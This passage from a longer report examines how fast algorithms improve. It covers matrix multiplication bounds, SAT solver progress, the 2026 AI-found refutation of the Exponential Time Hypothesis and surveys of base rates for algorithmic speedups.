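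Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the lower bound more surprising than the value because he had expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP. Colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence that ω = 2, but Aaronson had never seen a strong argument for it.

OpenAI formalized the theorem about the exponent in Lean. *Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) then built on that code to find the exponents of larger families of computations, and a separate proof checker accepted the formal proof. The simplest case of the paper's result is matrix multiplication, where the exponent is again 9/4.

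### How much faster multiplication could get

The exponent's drop from 2.371177 to 2.25 would have taken about 1,000 years at the average rate from 1990 to early 2026. At the average rate since 1969, it would have taken only 16 years, because the exponent fell much faster in the 1970s and 1980s. Both figures exceed the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump, but the exponent is a theoretical quantity. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a benchmark of a program using the 9/4 method, and Maier expects no change in practical computing.

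The lower bound also limits any future algorithm. OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n of at least 2, not counting additions. For n = 16,384, this minimum is about 1.5 billion, while the standard method uses n³, or about 4.4 trillion, multiplications, so no exact algorithm can reduce the number of multiplications by more than about 2,900-fold. For methods of Strassen's type, which multiply sums of entries from one matrix by sums of entries from the other, Wang and colleagues' result implies a minimum of n^(9/4), which lowers the limit to about 1,450-fold. Bläser's older bound had already ruled out savings of more than about 6,550-fold at this size, so for practical purposes the new theorem tightened the limit only moderately.

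The time saved would be much smaller on existing hardware. A processor has to read both matrices and write the result, moving about 1.6 billion bytes for 16-bit numbers. On an H100 that takes about half a millisecond, compared with 8.9 milliseconds for the school method. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the speedup would be about 18-fold, unless engineers changed the chip or kept more data in fast memory between layers.

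The parts of a training run other than matrix multiplication also limit the gain. If matrix multiplication took 95 percent of the time and became 2,900 times faster, the whole run would be only about 20 times faster. When a model generates text for one user, it usually multiplies its weights by one vector at a time. The school method already uses each weight only once in that case, so a faster way to multiply two large matrices doesn't help.

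### Savings outside the theorem

The lower bound applies to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. Neural networks don't need exact products, and their designers can choose which matrices to multiply, so AI developers can get around it in several ways.

One is to accept errors. A program can pick a tenth of the columns of the first matrix at random, multiply them by the matching rows of the second, and scale up the result by ten. This takes a tenth of the multiplications and gives the right answer on average, but with random errors. Amanov and colleagues point out that formulas whose error can be made arbitrarily small have the same exponent as exact ones, so the errors have to be large enough to matter.

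Another way to gain speed is to use shorter numbers. The theorem counts multiplications regardless of how much work each takes. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the school method takes a quarter as many single-bit products as multiplying two 16-bit numbers, so a chip can fit more 8-bit multipliers than 16-bit ones into the same area.

Developers can also set many of the weights to zero and skip them. If 90 percent of the weights in a layer are zero, a program needs only a tenth of the multiplications, although the running time often falls by less than that on processors designed for full matrices. A regular pattern in the weights can save even more multiplications. The fast Fourier transform, for instance, gets its speed from the pattern in a matrix that has no zeros.

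The network can also do fewer multiplications. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. This reduces the multiplications per token by a factor of about 18, though a network that used all its weights would probably be more capable.

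## Logical satisfiability

AI systems greatly improved the theory of matrix multiplication without changing the programs used in practice. The gap between theory and practice is even wider in logical satisfiability, the problem of finding true or false values that meet a list of conditions. Programs that solve it have become much faster since the 1990s, with no improvement in the worst-case guarantee on running time. In October 2026, AI systems proved a guarantee that researchers had assumed to be impossible in hundreds of published results, but it made no program faster.

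In the version called 3-SAT, each condition lists three variables or their opposites, and at least one of the three must hold. These conditions are called clauses. Here is a small formula with five of them:

1. not a, or not d, or e
2. not a, or not d, or not e
3. not a, or d, or f
4. not a, or d, or not f
5. a, or b, or c

Six variables have 2^6 = 64 combinations of values. Setting a to false and b to true satisfies every clause, whatever the values of the other four variables. In all, 24 of the 64 combinations work.

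Problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography can be written in this form. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which would prove P = NP.

### Backtracking and clause learning

In the early 1990s, the leading method was backtracking search. A program gives one variable a value, works out which other values this forces, and then chooses another variable. If a clause fails, the program goes back to the last choice and tries the opposite value.

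Suppose the program takes the variables in alphabetical order and tries true first. After it sets a, b, c and d to true, clause 1 forces e to be true, but clause 2 forces e to be false. It changes d to false, and clauses 3 and 4 then conflict over f. The program now changes c, although c is irrelevant to the conflicts, and meets the same two conflicts again. It fails eight times before it changes a to false. If there were 20 irrelevant variables between a and d instead of two, it would fail about two million times.

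Clause learning avoids this repetition by recording the cause of each conflict as a new clause. On the same formula, it works as follows.

1. The program sets a, b, c and d to true and meets the conflict over e.
2. It traces the two forced values of e back to earlier choices. Both depend only on a and d, so it adds the clause "not a, or not d".
3. It undoes b, c and d together and returns to the point where only a has a value. The new clause now forces d to be false.
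4. Clauses 3 and 4 conflict over f. Since a forced the value of d, the conflict depends only on a, so the program adds the clause "not a".
5. With a set to false, clauses 1 to 4 hold. Setting b to true satisfies clause 5.

This takes two failures, however many irrelevant variables there are. The solver GRASP introduced clause learning in 1996. Solvers spend most of their time finding forced values, and in 2001 Chaff added a faster way to do this. It watches only two entries in each clause and does not check the clause until one of them becomes false. If it watches d and f in clause 3, for example, setting a to true requires no work on that clause. Chaff also gives priority to variables that appear in recent conflicts.

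Neither idea improved the worst-case guarantee. A formula stating that 101 pigeons fit into 100 holes, one to a hole, obviously has no solution. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that showing this with the kind of proof clause learning produces takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Solvers became fast because most formulas that engineers want to solve are easier than these.

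### Old solvers on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared twenty years of progress in software with twenty years of progress in hardware. They ran three old solvers on a 2019 computer and three new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many formulas each solver solved. It also includes results for the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one.

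| Computer | GRASP (1996) | zChaff (2001) | siege (2003) | Glucose (2016) | CaDiCaL (2019) | MapleSAT (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 73 | 48 | 37 | 106 | 98 | 77 |
| 2019 | 76 | 71 | 93 | 188 | 190 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 77 to 106 formulas, slightly more than the 71 to 93 solved by the old solvers on the new computer. Changing both helped much more than changing either one. The best result for the old solvers on the old computer was 73. The new computer alone raised the best result by 20, the new solvers alone by 33, and both together by 122.

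The benefit of a better algorithm depended on the machine. On the old computer, MapleSAT solved only four more formulas than GRASP, but on the new one it solved 119 more. Some of the later methods may need more memory or processing power than a 1999 computer had.

The choice of formulas also affects the comparison. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older collection because it was too easy for new solvers, and passed over recent competition formulas because some were too large for the old computer. They warn that the result might not hold for other formulas or solvers. As with the mixed-integer solvers, the counts don't convert into a speedup because of the time limit.

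### Thirty years of competition winners

Solver developers have held regular competitions since 2002. For *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) collected most of the winners up to 2022, along with GRASP and the winner of a 1992 contest. They ran all these solvers on identical hardware, using six sets of competition formulas from 2002 to 2022 and a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula.

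Newer solvers generally solved more formulas on every set. Progress was slow in most years, with larger gains every three to five years. One of these gains came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. In the example above, clauses 1 and 2 together mean that a and d can't both be true, whatever e is. A program can replace them with "not a, or not d" and remove e from the formula. Removing f and then d the same way leaves "not a", which shows without any search that a must be false.

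A second large gain came sometime between 2016 and 2020, depending on the set of formulas. Biere and colleagues attribute it to a combination of techniques, including more aggressive removal of variables and the use of local search, which starts with a value for every variable and changes a few at a time.

If gains like these come every three to five years, they can average at most three to five years of progress at the long-run rate, well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. As with linear programming, the record looks more like steady growth in uneven steps.

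Experts disagree about how much has changed since Chaff. GRASP's creators, João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, have argued that there had been no major breakthrough in performance for nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues offer their results as evidence against this, but acknowledge that all of them compete in or organize the competitions and so have an interest in showing progress. Developers also tune their solvers on formulas from earlier competitions, which could inflate the gains on older formulas but can't explain the gains on formulas newer than the solver.

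The gains also depend on how people use a solver. Biere and colleagues describe another study that compared competition winners from 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat, a popular older solver. The task was to satisfy as many clauses as possible by calling the solver repeatedly. The newer solvers did better on only two families of problems.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorists have taken a different route, looking for algorithms with better guarantees. One simple method branches on a clause instead of a variable. At least one of the three entries must be true, so there are three cases: the first is true, the first is false and the second is true, or the first two are false and the third is true. These cases fix one, two and three variables respectively. If T(n) is the number of cases for n variables, then

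T(n) = T(n − 1) + T(n − 2) + T(n − 3),

which grows as about 1.84^n, compared with 2^n for exhaustive search. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a better branching method from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n steps. By October 2026, the best deterministic bound for deciding 3-SAT was about 1.328^n, or 2^(0.4092n).

For 100 variables, these improvements reduced the guaranteed maximum number of steps from about 10^30 to 2 × 10^12. But that maximum still grew exponentially with the number of variables, and formulas from industry can have more than 100,000 variables. In *CSE 599I Course Notes*, Beame (2024) wrote that after more than 50 years of effort, the best worst-case algorithms for satisfiability "barely improve on brute force".

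In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some constant c greater than 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. Under this hypothesis, researchers could keep reducing the coefficient in the exponent, now 0.4092, but never below some fixed positive number.

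The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own around the same time. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies checked their results in Lean. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead an outside review, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication.

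For n variables, the new algorithms take

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) eventually falls below any positive number, which contradicts the hypothesis, but it falls extremely slowly. For a million variables it is about 0.97. Even if C were 1, it would not drop below 0.4092 until n reached about 2^471, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial algorithm is still unknown.

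### How Anthropic's algorithm works

Both algorithms count the combinations that satisfy a formula, which also shows whether any exist. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's algorithm does this. In outline, the algorithm has five steps.

1. Divide the clauses into groups, and give each group its own copy of every variable it contains.
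2. For each group, make a table with a 1 for every setting of its copies that satisfies its clauses and a 0 for every other setting.
3. Add tests that equal 1 if two copies of the same variable agree and 0 if they don't. If we multiply all the tables and tests together for each possible setting and add up the results, the total is the number of satisfying combinations.
4. Arrange the groups in a square grid. Rewrite the tests as a sum of terms, some of them negative, such that each term is cheap to compute if we merge the groups in each row or in each column.
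5. For each term, merge in the cheaper direction. This leaves a problem of the same kind with far fewer groups, which the algorithm solves in the same way.

Computing the total in step 3 directly would be exhaustive search, so the saving comes from steps 4 and 5. Each extra level of merging multiplies the exponent of the running time by about 1/√2, but requires at least squaring the number of groups, K, which doubles log K. The exponent therefore falls in proportion to 1/√(log K).

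A formula with m clauses can fill at most m groups, which limits the saving to a factor of about √(log m). If a formula has many more clauses than variables, the algorithm first splits it into sparser formulas, which adds the factor of log log n.

OpenAI's algorithm reaches a similar bound by a different method, based on polynomials.

### The crossover size

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper tries every combination when there are fewer than about 2^(10^10) variables. A better version in an appendix does so for every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Szeider also checked the statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result,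 though with a somewhat weaker running time that still refutes the hypothesis.

An algorithm that beats exhaustive search on large problems beats the best earlier methods only on even larger ones. Majdoddin estimated these crossover sizes and reduced them for Anthropic's algorithm by choosing smaller groups, counting the shared copies exactly and using fast matrix multiplication for the smallest subproblems, among other changes.

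| Algorithm | Formulas | Estimated crossover size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | As many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes | As many clauses as variables | about 2^420 clauses |
| OpenAI's better version | As many clauses as variables | about 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
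| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes | Any 3-SAT formula | about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

These figures omit some smaller computational overheads, so the true crossover sizes are larger. The reduction to 2^420 applies only to formulas with few clauses. With 4.26 clauses per variable, close to the ratio at which random formulas are hardest, the figure is 2^10,766. Another researcher, Tulsyan, separately calculated the same 2^33,858 for the published algorithm, which supports the starting point of the comparison.

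Better engineering can't make this method practical. Majdoddin proved that, ignoring smaller terms in the running time, no algorithm that merges groups on a grid in this way can beat the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Lowering this threshold much would require the exponent to fall with a power of the number of groups instead of a power of its logarithm, and no known construction achieves this.

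Simpler proofs of the refutation appeared quickly, but a simpler proof doesn't necessarily give a faster algorithm. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Shiva Kintali posted a shorter version of its proof. For each ε greater than 0, it gives an algorithm that takes C × (n + m + 1)^c × 2^(εn) steps on n variables and m clauses. C and c depend on ε, and the formula doesn't specify their values, so it gives no crossover size. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published what they call an elementary refutation, which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites. Even the lowest of the estimates above, 2^420, is far larger than any formula that could exist, so the algorithms are galactic.

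### What the refutation reopens

The refutation matters mainly because researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. One of these is vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. A computer can quickly translate a 3-SAT formula into a vertex cover problem of roughly the same size, so a much faster algorithm for vertex cover would also solve 3-SAT faster. If the hypothesis were true, no algorithm for vertex cover could have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of points.

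That argument no longer works, and such algorithms now exist. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the refutation gives such algorithms for vertex cover and several related problems, because these problems also translate back into 3-SAT. The refutation does not clearly do the same for problems that require the chosen points to form a connected network, because the natural way to express that requirement needs about n log n variables for n points, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the saving.

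Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that most of the old conclusions need only small changes. They propose returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, that satisfiability on an input of length L can't be solved in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε greater than 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n. For vertex cover, it still rules out an exponent of n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues contrast their view with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

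However, the weaker hypothesis allows some speedups that the old one ruled out. One problem starts with k rows of k points, with links between some of them, and asks for one point from each row such that every two chosen points are linked. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, or 2^(k log k). An algorithm that takes about 2^k steps would contradict the old hypothesis but not the weaker one. For k = 20, it would reduce about 10^26 steps to about a million, ignoring constant factors. No such algorithm is known, and Szeider has proposed a separate hypothesis under which none exists.

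The refutation could matter more for problems that already have polynomial algorithms. A stronger version of the hypothesis stated that as clauses get longer, the best possible algorithm gets arbitrarily close to exhaustive search. This is also false, because the new algorithms work for clauses of any fixed length. Anthropic cites a paper by Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk on edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. The standard method takes about n² steps for two n-letter texts. Backurs and Indyk proved that no algorithm could reduce the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount unless the stronger hypothesis was false.

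For texts of a million letters, an algorithm that took n^1.5 steps would be about a thousand times faster than the standard method, ignoring constant factors. The refutation removes this argument against such an algorithm but doesn't provide the algorithm. Brunner and colleagues say that a related hypothesis about formulas with clauses of unlimited length also remains open. Researchers may be able to use it to restore some of the lost results.

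## How often large speedups have arrived

The FFT and the simplex method are famous partly because their gains were so large, so cases like these can't show how often large gains happen. Few people write histories of problems whose best algorithm hasn't changed in fifty years. Grace raises this concern about evidence on algorithms in general and recommends relying more on tests planned before the results were known.

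Satisfiability shows how large the bias can be. João Marques-Silva, who co-created the GRASP solver, collected formulas to illustrate how quickly solvers had improved. The solving time for one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, a gain of about 5.6-fold a year, though faster computers may explain some of it. Grace compared the best times on 189 formulas that appeared in two successive solver competitions between 2007 and 2011. Those times fell by an average of 35 percent in two years, or about 1.2-fold a year.

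### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson chose problems by a rule that doesn't directly depend on how much progress was made on them. They identified 11 subfields that leading universities teach and took one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, for a total of 57 because some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades. They included a problem if a textbook author thought it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper addressed it. This gave 113 algorithm families, which they traced through more than 1,137 papers. The rule isn't perfectly neutral, since textbook authors probably prefer problems with interesting algorithms.

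The 113 families contain about eight algorithms each, or roughly 900 in total. Sherry and Thompson count an algorithm as an improvement only if it solves the problem exactly and has a better worst-case asymptotic running time than any before it. By that standard, about one in five of the algorithms that came after the original in each family was an improvement. That makes 163 improvements, or 1.44 per family.

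Algorithms for finding the run of numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers improved unusually often. In 1977, Ulf Grenander proposed a method that took on the order of n³ steps. Within two years, Grenander had reduced this to n² and Michael Shamos to n log n, and Jay Kadane reached n in 1982. Reading the list takes n steps, so no further asymptotic improvement was possible.

Just under half of the algorithm families had little or no gain, even for large inputs. But 14 percent gained an average of more than 1,000 percent a year, because they went from exponential to polynomial time.

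One of these families is about choosing the order in which to multiply a chain of matrices. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) gives an example in which A is 6×5, B is 5×8 and C is 8×4. Computing the product as (AB)C takes 432 multiplications, while A(BC) takes 280. For a chain of n matrices, checking every order takes exponential time. S. S. Godbole published an n³ method in 1973, and T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing reached n log n in the early 1980s.

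The figure of 1,000 percent a year is misleading as a measure of pace. Suppose a family went from 2ⁿ steps to n³ over 50 years. For n = 1,000, the calculated gain is a factor of about 10^292, or an average of about 690,000-fold a year. But nobody could have run the first algorithm on an input of that size. For users, an impossible computation became possible, probably within a few years. When a family goes from one exponential running time to another, Sherry and Thompson count no gain, because large inputs are still out of reach.

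For the other families, the gain depended heavily on the size of the input. The table compares algorithms with hardware, whose progress is measured by the average growth of a standard processor benchmark from 1978 to 2017. The last column shows how many years of progress at the median rate would match a single improvement from n³ to n², which divides the number of steps by n.

| Input size n | Median gain per year | Families that beat hardware | Value of going from n³ to n² |
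|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% | 119 years |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% | 99 years |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% | 84 years |

The median algorithm family has improved faster than hardware only for inputs of about a trillion items or more. But a single improvement can equal about a century of progress at the median rate. Even if a family had gone 40 years without an improvement, going from n³ to n² would still be a jump of 44 to 79 years, far above the ten years AI Impacts requires to call a jump substantial.

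Sherry and Thompson also estimated that from 1940 to 2019, a family at n³ had an average 1.55 percent chance each year of moving to n², and a family at n² had a 0.5 percent chance of moving to n. At those rates, the chance of making the move within a decade is about 14 percent for an n³ family and about 5 percent for an n² family.

These probabilities are rough. They are averages over years, and each year has equal weight however many families existed at the time. If there were only two n³ families in some year of the 1940s and one improved, that year would count as much as a later year in which ten out of twenty improved. Sherry and Thompson also round running times up, so an improvement from n^2.1 to n² counts as one from n³ to n². For a million items, the first is a speedup of about four times and the second is a speedup of a million times.

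Progress was fastest in the 1970s, when researchers improved about a third of the families known at the time. By the 2010s the share had fallen to 7 percent, according to Liu.

The results don't seem to depend much on how the problems are grouped. An earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson had 128 families instead of 113. Its median rates were the same, and it put the share with transformative gains at 13 percent. But both versions use the same textbooks, so they would share any bias in what those textbooks cover.

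### Checking the constant factors

These figures exclude constant factors, which make some algorithms useless in practice. If algorithms with better asymptotic running times usually had larger constant factors, the survey would overstate progress.

Only 11 percent of the papers gave the number of steps their algorithm takes. For many of the others, Sherry and Thompson counted the steps from the outline of the program. Counting sort, for example, has four loops that each go through the list once, so it takes 4n steps for a list of n items. They managed to count the steps of both the first and the last algorithm in 65 percent of the families. For inputs of a million items, the gain was nearly the same with or without constant factors, such as the 4 in 4n.

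This is good evidence that most textbook algorithms are not galactic. It is weaker evidence about the remaining 35 percent of families, since complicated algorithms tend to have larger constant factors and their steps are harder to count. Sherry and Thompson name matrix multiplication as an exception for this reason. Step counts also leave out the time a computer spends moving data.

### A base rate for algorithms

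To get a base rate, we divide the number of improvements by the number of years in which the families could have improved. Families began at different times, so that second number needs an assumption. If the average family had 50 years in which it could have improved, the rate is

163 / (113 × 50) = 0.029,

or about 3 percent per family per year. The true average can't be more than 80 years, because Sherry and Thompson count only the years from 1940 to 2019. The table shows how the result changes with the assumption. Its last two rows instead use the share of families that improved at least once in a given decade, from Liu, converted into a constant yearly chance.

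| Assumption | Improvements per family per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years per family | 4.8% | 21 years |
| 50 years per family | 2.9% | 35 years |
| 80 years per family | 1.8% | 55 years |
| The 1970s only | 4.0% | 25 years |
| The 2010s only | 0.7% | 138 years |

The choice of period matters more than the assumed number of years. Someone forecasting from the state of the field in 2019 should probably have started closer to 0.7 percent than 3 percent.

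Even if each algorithm family had only a 3 percent chance of an improvement each year, 113 families would have about three improvements a year, but the users of any one algorithm would typically wait decades for one.

Most of these improvements were not breakthroughs. Going from n^2.9 to n^2.8 counts as an improvement, but it makes an algorithm only about four times faster for a million items. To estimate the rate of transformative gains, we can start with the 14 percent of families that had one, or about 16 families. If each of them had one such gain in 50 years, the rate across all 113 families is 16 / (113 × 50), or about 0.3 percent per family per year. Assuming 30 or 80 years instead gives 0.5 or 0.2 percent.

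Improvements also come in clusters, so a constant yearly chance describes any single family poorly. The largest-sum problem had three improvements within about five years and then none. Since almost half of the families gained little or nothing, most of the 163 improvements probably belong to the other half, at close to three per family. A recent improvement may therefore suggest that another will follow soon, unless the new algorithm is already as good as possible.

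### How much room is left

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that every algorithm needs at least a certain number of steps. Sorting is the standard example. A list of ten different numbers can be in any of 3,628,800 orders. Comparing two entries has two possible outcomes, so each comparison can at best halve the number of orders that remain possible. Getting down to one order takes 22 halvings, so no method can always sort ten numbers with fewer than 22 comparisons.

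By the same argument, sorting a million numbers takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Mergesort, which sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves, needs at most about 19 million, so no other method based on comparisons can reduce the worst case by more than about 2.5 percent.

For each of the 113 families, Liu compared the running time of the best known algorithm with the best proven lower bound. In 64 percent of families, the two matched apart from constant factors, so no asymptotic improvement was possible. In another 15 percent, the gap was smaller than a factor of n. Only 4 families still had room for an exponential gain.

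Later papers by the same MIT group give different figures for the optimal share. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives 64 percent, as in the original, while *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives around half. The 2026 paper also cites a later working paper, which may have revised the count.

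The share of problem families counted as already optimal depends heavily on how hard problems are treated. Liu counts problems such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, as already optimal. Their best exact algorithms take exponential time, and polynomial ones are impossible if P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. The list has 22 families with an exponential minimum, and most of these minimums depend on P ≠ NP. If none of the 22 counted as optimal, the share would be about 45 percent.

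Two other minimums in the list, for edit distance and for maximum flow (the problem of sending as much as possible through a network with limited capacity), depended on the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Most researchers believed this hypothesis in 2021, but the satisfiability algorithms of October 2026 disproved it. If both families no longer count as optimal, the optimal share falls by less than two percentage points. For matrix multiplication, the gap between the minimum and the best known algorithm has almost closed. Liu's best minimum was the time needed to read the input, but OpenAI's lower bound of November 2026 has the same exponent as the algorithm, 9/4.

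A family counted as "close to optimal" could still have room for a large speedup. The 15 percent of families with a gap smaller than a factor of n could include one with a gap of √n, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million items. The comparison also ignores constant factors.

Still, the results help explain the slowdown since the 1970s. About 8 of the 113 families improved in the 2010s, or about 0.7 percent a year. If we leave out the 64 percent that can't improve, those 8 came from about 40 to 50 families, and the rate rises to about 2 percent a year. So progress on problems that still had room for improvement may have slowed much less than progress overall. We can't calculate a comparable rate for the 1970s without knowing how many families were already optimal then.

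The 0.3 percent rate of transformative gains is a poor guide to future gains on these problems. Most families that went from exponential to polynomial time can't do so again, and unless P = NP, only four others are known to have room for that improvement. Newly posed problems could have more room for such gains. Sherry and Thompson found that 31 percent of families started with an exponential algorithm, often because the first method was to try every possibility.

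### Memory, parallel and approximate algorithms

A count of steps for exact answers misses other ways to make a computation cheaper. The MIT group has since surveyed three of them.

Algorithms can also improve by using less memory. Rome and colleagues worked out the memory needs of more than 800 algorithms in 118 families. In nearly 80 percent of families, working memory needs had not improved asymptotically since the first algorithm. Many had little room to improve, because 84 percent of families already have an algorithm whose working memory grows no faster than the input. Memory chips got about 3 percent faster each year, and in the rest of the families, memory needs fell faster than that.

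Using less memory can make a program faster by keeping its data in the processor's small, fast memory. But in 17 percent of families, the fastest algorithm is not the one that uses the least memory. For these problems, which algorithm is better depends on the machine.

Another way to speed up a computation is to divide the work among many processors. Since the 1980s, more problems have gained from parallel algorithms than from sequential ones, according to Tontici's 2024 thesis, *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, which the group summarizes on its website, Algorithm Wiki. Li and colleagues report that typical speedups in that survey were 10- to 100-fold on a personal computer and about a millionfold on a supercomputer. However, these gains reduce the waiting time and not the total computation, so a company that pays for every hour of processor time would save little.

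The third is to accept an answer that is slightly wrong. Finding the shortest route for one travelling salesman problem with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

Gains as large as this are rare. Li and colleagues examined 118 problems and found that about 20 percent had benefited significantly from approximation. Of the problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm for exact answers, between a quarter and a third had one for approximate answers. But when they calculated the speedup for specific input sizes and error limits, 85 to 90 percent of all problems had no noticeable gain. Most gains were either negligible or enormous.

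Unlike exact algorithms, approximate ones have kept improving steadily. In each decade since the 1970s, they have brought gains on 8 to 12 percent of the problems, or roughly 1 percent a year. Including them would raise the base rate for the 2010s from 0.7 to nearly 2 percent a year, if none of the gains overlapped.

Li and colleagues caution against expecting neural networks, which also give approximate answers, to find fast approximations for most problems. If textbook problems are typical, few problems have approximate methods with guaranteed accuracy, and many of the shortcuts that neural networks learn will lack that guarantee too. This argument concerns reliability, and a network can still be useful on ordinary inputs without a guarantee.

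### Measured performance

Grace looked at the performance of actual programs in six areas: satisfiability, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes linear programming) and machine learning. Progress was mostly incremental, and fairly smooth over periods of a few years. Better algorithms contributed between 50% and about 100% as much as better hardware.

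Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent. Go programs improved by about one stone a year, where a stone is the unit of handicap given to weaker players. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power increased ten-thousandfold.

But some progress came in sudden jumps. On one list of chess ratings that kept hardware constant, nearly all the progress after 2006 seemed to come in a single jump, with a new version of the program Rybka. In machine learning, accuracy gains were slowing in many areas, but in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of about 15 percent in an image-recognition contest, compared with about 25 percent for rival programs.

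AI Impacts later checked both areas against its ten-year threshold. AlexNet fell short, but the comparison is weak because the earlier trend covered only two years. A longer series of chess ratings, from 1984 to 2018, also contained no jump that large. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that the most unusual point was in 2008, when the best program was about four years ahead of the trend. That year, the Swedish association that compiled the ratings moved to faster computers, which raised ratings by an average of 120 points. At 50 points a year, that is 2.4 years of progress, so new hardware may explain more than half of the jump.

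Outside computing, AI Impacts examined 38 technology trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Twelve had at least one clear jump equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous pace. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year and accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in the trends. Because the selection favored trends with jumps, the rate is at best a loose upper limit on how often they occur in technology in general.

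Measured by step count, algorithms progress in large jumps much more often than this. An algorithm family at n³ had a 1.55 percent chance each year of moving to n², which can equal about a century of progress at the median rate. Such moves were more than ten times as frequent as large jumps in a set of technology trends that were chosen because they had large jumps. The comparison is loose because it measures algorithms against the whole field's median and each technology against its own past. But the difference is large, and it is the opposite of what Grace found for actual programs.

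### Why step counts jump and measured speeds rise smoothly

Part of the explanation is that a step count changes only when somebody finds a new algorithm. Suppose a program uses an n² method on lists of 1,000 items, and programmers make it 10 percent faster every year. The step count stays flat for 20 years, then falls 100-fold when somebody finds an n log n method. By then, the old program runs 6.7 times as fast as it did at the start. If the new method's constant factor is ten times that of the original program, its first version is ten times as fast as the original. Users get a speedup of about 50 percent at first, and more as programmers tune the new method.

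Averaging over many problems smooths the record further. Suppose there are 100 problems, and each has a 3 percent chance every year of becoming 100 times faster to solve. Any one problem takes about 33 years on average to jump, and then the whole gain arrives at once. But in a typical year three of the 100 problems jump, which raises the average speed (the geometric mean) by a factor of 100^0.03, or 15 percent. The average stays flat in a year with no jumps and rises 32 percent in a year with six. Over a decade about 30 problems jump, and the average rises about fourfold.

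The satisfiability competitions fit this pattern. Solving time fell by an average of 35 percent in two years, but the change varied from almost no improvement for some formulas to almost complete elimination of the solving time for others, and some took longer than before. The formulas that were slowest to begin with improved most. Those that had taken over 100 seconds improved by 24 percent a year, compared with 9 percent for those that had taken less than a second.

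The unit of measurement can also make a large speedup look small. Grace reports a rule of thumb among chess programmers that doubling a computer's speed adds about 60 Elo points. A tenfold speedup is 3.3 doublings, or about 200 points, which is only four years of progress at the usual rate. Chess programs search through possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies with each extra move, so even a much faster program can search only slightly further ahead.

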